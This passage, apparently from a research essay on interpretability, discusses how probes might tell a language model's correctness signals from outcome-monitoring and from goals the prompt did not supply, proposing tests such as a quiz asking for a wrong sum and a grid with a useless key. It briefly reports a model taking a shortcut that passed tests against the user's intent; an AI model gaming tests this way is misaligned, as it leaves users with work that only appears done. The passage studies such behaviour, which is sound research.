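Researchers choose the labels for every supervised probe, and they may choose the wrong standard for what counts as an error. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that observers can reasonably guess an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but are much less certain which drives, if any, a language model has. If the model's beliefs are also uncertain, many combinations of beliefs and goals could explain the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which one is right.

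The two-instruction test reduces this problem because the request determines which result counts as success, but it still assumes that the agent has adopted the request as its aim. When a shortcut passed the tests, the reading on Claude's "desperate" direction fell. That fall was misleading by the user's standard, but it fitted the narrower aim of passing the tests quite well. Researchers could score the same readings against several possible aims and see which fits best. However, they could compare only aims they had thought of, and only in situations where those aims count different results as success.

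A general signal of correctness could also be mistaken for outcome-monitoring, because most requests are for correct answers. Suppose a teacher writing a quiz asks for a plausible wrong answer to 467+385, and the model gives 842. A correctness signal would still mark 842 as wrong, while an outcome-monitoring signal should stay low because the model gave the teacher what she asked for. Researchers could run this test with existing arithmetic probes. A probe that still marks 842 as wrong wouldn't rule out outcome-monitoring elsewhere in the network, since a model might have both kinds of signal.

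Even a signal that passes every test might concern only the task in the prompt. Christiano's objection applies here, since an agent that checks its work against a request may drop that standard as soon as the request changes. Outcome-monitoring on an assigned task would show that a model has one of the abilities it would need to pursue goals of its own, but it isn't evidence that the model has such goals.

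An error signal would be evidence of an unassigned goal only if it reflected a standard that the prompt didn't supply. Suppose the instructions for the grid mentioned only the goal square, but the agent's error signal dropped when it picked up the useless key. The signal would then be tracking progress by some standard from the model's training. That still wouldn't be wanting in Soares's sense, which requires the system to keep returning to its target. Researchers could test for that persistence by putting a wall in front of the key and seeing whether the agent goes around it.
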